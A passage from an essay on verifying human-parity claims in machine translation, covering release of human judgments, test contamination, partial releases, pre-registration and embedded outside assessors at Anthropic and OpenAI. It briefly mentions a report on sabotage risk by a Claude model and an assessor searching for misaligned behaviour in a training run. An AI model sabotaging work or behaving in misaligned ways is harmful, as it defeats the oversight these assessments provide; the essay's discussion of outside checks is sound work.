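| Zouhar and colleagues, Last Translation Benchmark | Contributors, each checked by another contributor | Difficult examples, human translations and pass criteria | Run any model on the same examples and dispute individual criteria |
| Zheng and colleagues, test of TransRubric | 10 professional annotators | Average spread and agreement rates | Convert agreement rates into counts |
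| Zheng and colleagues, game translation | Human raters, number not given | Four error rates and one overall rating per model | Estimate the error counts |

The Last Translation Benchmark reduces the need to repeat human evaluations. Human scores from different campaigns aren't comparable, so researchers who want to add a new model usually have to pay people to judge the old models' translations again. The benchmark instead uses a language model to check each new translation against the published criteria. Outsiders can reject a criterion they consider unfair and recalculate the pass rate, which they can't do with a single overall score.

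### Disclosure as a condition of entry

To take part in WMT 2026, teams had to complete a questionnaire about their model and submit a paper describing how they built it. Teams in the "constrained" track, for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, also had to release the model under an open licence. Outsiders can run these models on new text, which they could never do with Microsoft's 2018 research system.

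The rules don't require the same from larger or proprietary models. For those, outsiders have the translations that WMT collected but may not be able to reproduce them after the developer updates or withdraws the model.

Openness is particularly valuable here because some of WMT's sponsors also build translation systems. Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Tencent helped pay for the test translations and human evaluation in 2026. The released judgments let competitors and independent researchers look for signs that anyone influenced the results, though sponsorship alone doesn't show that anyone did. WMT allows free use of the data for research and asks users to cite its overview paper. Anyone who wants to use the data for another purpose, such as a commercial product, has to consult the owners of the original texts.

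Outside WMT, researchers often have no human judgments to release. Zouhar and Kocmi found no human evaluation in 55 of 82 papers, which is still an improvement on a 2021 survey by Marie and colleagues that found none in more than 90% of 769 papers. The two surveys cover different sets of papers, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining papers came with individual scores, and a paper that reports a human evaluation may still print only averages, as Tencent's does. Publishing the scores from Tencent's ten annotators would have required 6,510 rows, about a quarter as many as Microsoft's raters produced in 2018.

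## Reasons to withhold data, and outside checks that need less disclosure

One reason to withhold evaluation data is to protect raters' privacy, but identifying raters only by random codes addresses most of that concern. The other reasons mostly concern the test text, the reference translations or the system outputs, and few of them justify withholding the scores as well.

### Contamination

Developers collect training text from the web, so a public test set can end up in the training data of the next model. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this inflates translation scores. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then continued training with examples from the WMT 2023 test set mixed in. They varied when the examples appeared, how often, and whether the models saw the source text, the reference translation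 or both.

When the models saw the source text and reference together, BLEU scores rose by up to 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. Seeing only one of the two had smaller and less consistent effects. Good translations are also useful training material, so the researchers checked whether the models had become better translators. The models improved far less on WMT's 2024 test, which they had not seen; the average gain on the leaked test was up to 26 points larger.

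Some of these models were trained on 100 copies of each example, which is unlikely to happen by accident, though even a single copy affected the larger model. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that about 10% of their test examples already overlapped with the public training data they started from. They searched for source texts and references separately, so this figure doesn't show how many complete pairs had leaked.

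Rewording a leaked test does not make it safe to use again. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Bloomz, a model trained on FLORES-200, a test with the same sentences in about 200 languages. Bloomz had BLEU scores of 40 to 90 when translating these sentences into eight of the languages. When it translated other texts from English, it scored close to zero for three of the eight, so it had memorised the answers. The researchers then reworded the source sentences by replacing them with another model's translations from Portuguese. Bloomz still scored above 60 when translating from five languages into Tamil.

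Replacing all the names in the source sentences lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points, and Tan and colleagues suggest this as a test for memorisation. The test is weak by itself, since Llama, which has no reported training on FLORES, also lost about 10 points, presumably because the references still contained the original names.

Contamination can also spread between language pairs. When the researchers trained Llama on FLORES sentences paired with English, its BLEU scores rose for most pairs that were not in the training, by up to 16 points. A developer who publishes a Tamil reference for an English text may therefore spoil a later test of French-to-Tamil translation.

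These results are a good reason to keep source texts and references private until a test is over. Contamination could inflate human ratings as well as BLEU, because a system that reproduces a memorised human translation could earn human-level scores from raters. But releasing the texts afterwards can't affect the results of a system that the developer has already tested, and a table of scores contains no translation to memorise. Old tests also help detect contamination, since Kocyigit and colleagues exposed the inflated scores by comparing a leaked test with a fresh one.

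### Tuning to raters and criteria

Developers can learn what raters like from published judgments. Kanojia and colleagues used WMT's 2025 scores for 25,824 translations to choose an automatic metric for selecting their machine-made references. They disclosed this use, which is legitimate. But a company could also learn from such scores that, for example, crowd workers prefer literal translations, and then make its output more literal to raise its ratings without making it more useful.

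New text and new raters limit this advantage. The metric that looked best on the 2025 judgments still chose many translations in 2026 that human raters then scored poorly. A system tuned to the tastes of one group of raters may not suit another group.

Detailed grading criteria are riskier to publish than scores because they work much like an answer key. In the Last Translation Benchmark, models passed most of the examples once they had seen the criteria. Zouhar and colleagues also had models write their own criteria before translating, but this raised the average pass rate only from 7.2% to 12.9%, so the benefit came mainly from the specific hints in the human-written criteria.

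The benchmark's creators publish the criteria anyway. They ask developers not to train on the criteria, and their public leaderboard separates translations made with them from those made without. A developer could ignore the request and still submit its translations as made without the criteria, so the planned releases of new examples offer better protection.

### Copyright, dangerous content and secrecy

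A developer may have permission to test its system on a news article but not to republish it. Publishing a translation of the article may also need permission, so copyright can affect the outputs and references as well as the source text. The developer can still publish the scores, with enough information for others to obtain the article, as Hassan and colleagues did for the Chinese source text. For a new test, the developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing text it may redistribute.

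Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors. If specialists grade a model's answers to 200 questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, the questions, answers and graders' comments could all be useful to an attacker. Publishing only the scores, with random codes in place of the questions and graders' names, would still let outsiders see whether the specialists agreed and whether one lenient grader decided the result. Any description of the questions would have to stay broad, because a high score next to a technique's name would show an attacker where the model can help.

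Companies also want to protect unreleased models. In a letter to a committee of the UK House of Commons, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply information removed from an outside assessment of the company's research. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify" the assessment.

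This argument is stronger for claims about research speed than for claims about translation quality, because evidence of research speed may include training methods. Microsoft published its research systems' translations more than a year before it had production models that drew on those systems. A developer that doesn't want to reveal which models it is testing can identify them by code. If it announces that one of them matches human translators, it has already chosen to disclose something about that model.

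Cost can justify running fewer human evaluations, but it is a poor reason to keep a finished one private. References and ratings are expensive to collect, while publishing them mainly adds documentation, permissions and legal review. Much of this work costs less if the developer does it before hiring raters. A developer that consults its lawyers only after seeing the results can also use their objections to bury unfavourable ones. Outside evaluators may need company approval to publish too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in June 2026 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

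### Partial releases

A developer with a sound reason to withhold something can usually still let outsiders make some of the checks:

| Measure | What outsiders can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full release once the result is final | Everything | Errors in the claim before the release |
| Public random sample, private remainder | The sample in full; the overall average approximately | Small differences between systems |
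| Scores and identifiers without texts | Averages, standardisation, rater agreement, number of distinct segments, statistical power | Errors that raters overlooked; a poor human translation |
| Access on application | Everything, if the gatekeeper accepts them | Whatever rejected applicants would have found |
| Recomputation by a trusted party | Only the trusted party's conclusions | Problems the trusted party didn't look for |

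Delaying the release is the best protection against contamination and tuning because outsiders can still run every check. WMT gave its 2026 entrants the source texts first and released the human scores after they had submitted their translations. A company can do the same by publishing everything on the day it announces its result and using a new test set next time.

If the company needs to keep the test private for one more model, it can publish a release date and a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short string calculated from their contents. Changing even one score changes the hash, so outsiders can later confirm that the company released the files it had on the day of the announcement. The delay should be short, since news outlets repeated Microsoft's claim within 24 hours.

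A public sample works only if the developer can't choose its contents. It could publish a hash of the full numbered list of segments, then draw the sample with a public lottery result from a later date. Suppose that the test has 2,000 segments, that 200 become public, and that the gap between human and machine scores varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap in the sample will usually be within about 3.3 points of the average gap in the full test:

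$$1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{200}} \times \sqrt{1-\frac{200}{2{,}000}} \approx 3.3$$

Outsiders could therefore detect a gap misreported by 10 points, but they couldn't confirm the half-point difference in Microsoft's headline result. Keeping the remaining segments private also helps in checking later models, because a model that does much better on the public segments than on the private ones probably had the public ones in its training data.

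Critics could have run some checks on Microsoft's data without seeing any text. They could have counted the distinct segments from the scores and identifiers alone, and separated the forward and reverse segments if there were also a column for original language. But they would have needed the text to have professional translators compare whole documents.

Giving data only to approved applicants preserves more checks, but the developer may turn away its most determined critics. Applicants should have the right to publish without the developer's approval, and those who decide on applications should publish how many they refused and why.

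A trusted party can read material that nobody else may see. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026). For a human evaluation, the trusted party could also run analysis scripts that outsiders send in and return only the totals. Critics could then test ideas the trusted party had not thought of, without seeing any of the texts.

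### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors access to unpublished material. These assessments mainly concern safety and the pace of research, but companies could use the same arrangements to have claims about human-level performance checked.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in the company's offices with its equipment. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

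METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, had broader limits because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On one benchmark index, METR's estimate was 1.9, but other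 analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An open dataset would let readers choose among those analyses.

Still, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private versions, which no outsider could do. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and describing a factor above 2 as plausible. Readers of only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

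OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

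The other two have described their terms in more detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions from Apollo Research.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
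| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to an agreed scope | Selected models and evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Public report, but no results for internal-only models |
| Possible redactions | Narrow preset categories; any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
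| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether it considers the redactions justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see what the public report leaves out. These terms are better than the ones in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post.

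The arrangements have critics. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its own access also falls short of that.

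An embedded team can see far more than a public dataset would show, but fewer people get to look, and the company sets the terms. The number of people matters because critics look for different things. In Microsoft's case, three teams of critics found different problems, and one found weaknesses in the other two teams' re-evaluations. A single team inside Microsoft might have found one of these problems and missed the rest, and nobody could have checked its work as the critics' work was checked.

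A company could combine partial release with an outside check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims and report the results publicly. An assessor could check a claim such as "Raters found no difference between our system and a professional translation." The company could publish the scores and let the assessor inspect the confidential text, and the assessor could then report whether the scores match the text.

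### What a full release leaves out

Even a fully documented dataset doesn't show how many other evaluations the developer ran. This is a particular problem if parity means that a test found no significant difference. Suppose that the human translation is better and that each evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the developer runs five independent evaluations, the probability that at least one misses the difference is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the chance of detection is 50%, roughly what it was for a modest difference with Microsoft's sample, that probability rises to 97%. The developer could then publish the complete data from only an evaluation that missed the difference, and outsiders who reanalyzed the data would get the same false finding of parity.

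Microsoft reported all six of its campaigns. If it had published only the one in which Combo-6 scored higher than the human translation, its claim would have looked stronger.

A developer can also choose which comparison to report after seeing the scores. With three human translations, two ways of averaging and two rules for excluding raters, it has twelve results to choose from. Outsiders with the data can calculate all twelve and see whether the reported one is unusual, but they can't tell which one the developer had planned to report.

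False data are harder to detect. Implausible timings or a rater whose scores follow a pattern may reveal invented judgments, but a careful fraudster would avoid both. Rating the same translations again helps detect false scores, but not whether somebody corrected the machine's output by hand before releasing it. To detect that, outsiders need access to the system, or an assessor has to inspect the original files and the records of payments to raters.

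Pre-registration shows readers which comparisons the developer chose before seeing the results. Before collecting any judgments, the developer deposits a dated plan in a public registry that doesn't allow later changes. The plan should state the exact claim, the human translation used for comparison, the number of segments, the rules for excluding raters, the statistical test and, for an equivalence test, the margin. The developer can still run other analyses, but readers will know they weren't in the original plan. If the plan would reveal an unreleased product, the developer can deposit it privately and publish only its hash.

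A plan for one evaluation doesn't reveal the others, so the developer also needs a log of all its human evaluations. Each evaluation would get a number before the raters start, and the log would list its date, purpose, sample size and result, with the systems identified by code. Abandoned evaluations would stay in the log with the reason for stopping. The log would also include pilots, because a developer could otherwise leave out an unfavourable evaluation by relabelling it as a pilot.

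A dishonest developer could leave an evaluation campaign out of the log. An embedded assessor could make this harder to hide by comparing the log with vendors' invoices and the rating software's records, without publishing any of them. Matching forty paid campaigns to forty log entries, for example, requires no access to model architecture and reveals no test text.

### Incentives to release data

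Microsoft's claim became the standard example of a mistaken parity claim partly because Microsoft released its data, which Google and SDL had not done. Another company could conclude that it is safest to announce a result and withhold the evidence. Releasing the data adds some credibility to a true claim, but it also lets others disprove a false one. Without the data, critics have little more than suspicion.

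Companies get some credit for openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency. But the index grades companies on their safety practices as a whole, so an unsupported claim about translation quality is unlikely to lower a company's ranking.

Reviewers have more influence over individual claims. They could require any paper with "human parity" in its title or abstract to include the raw annotations, or else to give a specific reason for withholding them and take one of the partial measures above. A programme committee member could also try to reproduce the main table from the files. Journals can go further by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. The researchers then get published even if the human translator does better than the system, so they have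 less reason to hide that outcome. None of this would affect a company that makes its claim only in a press release.

Large customers could ask for the individual scores before signing a contract, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A hospital or law firm could also have its own translators judge a random sample of the system's translations of its documents. The buyer would learn more about how well the system meets its needs than it would from a test on news, but other buyers would benefit only if it published the results.

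Regulators could require a company that advertises human-level performance to keep the judgments, outputs and campaign log for several years and to produce them on request. Officials could then inspect copyrighted or confidential material without publishing it. They would need the legal power to demand this material, since a company may otherwise refuse, as Anthropic did when it declined to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A regulator would therefore need staff who can rerun the analysis, or a budget to hire people who can.
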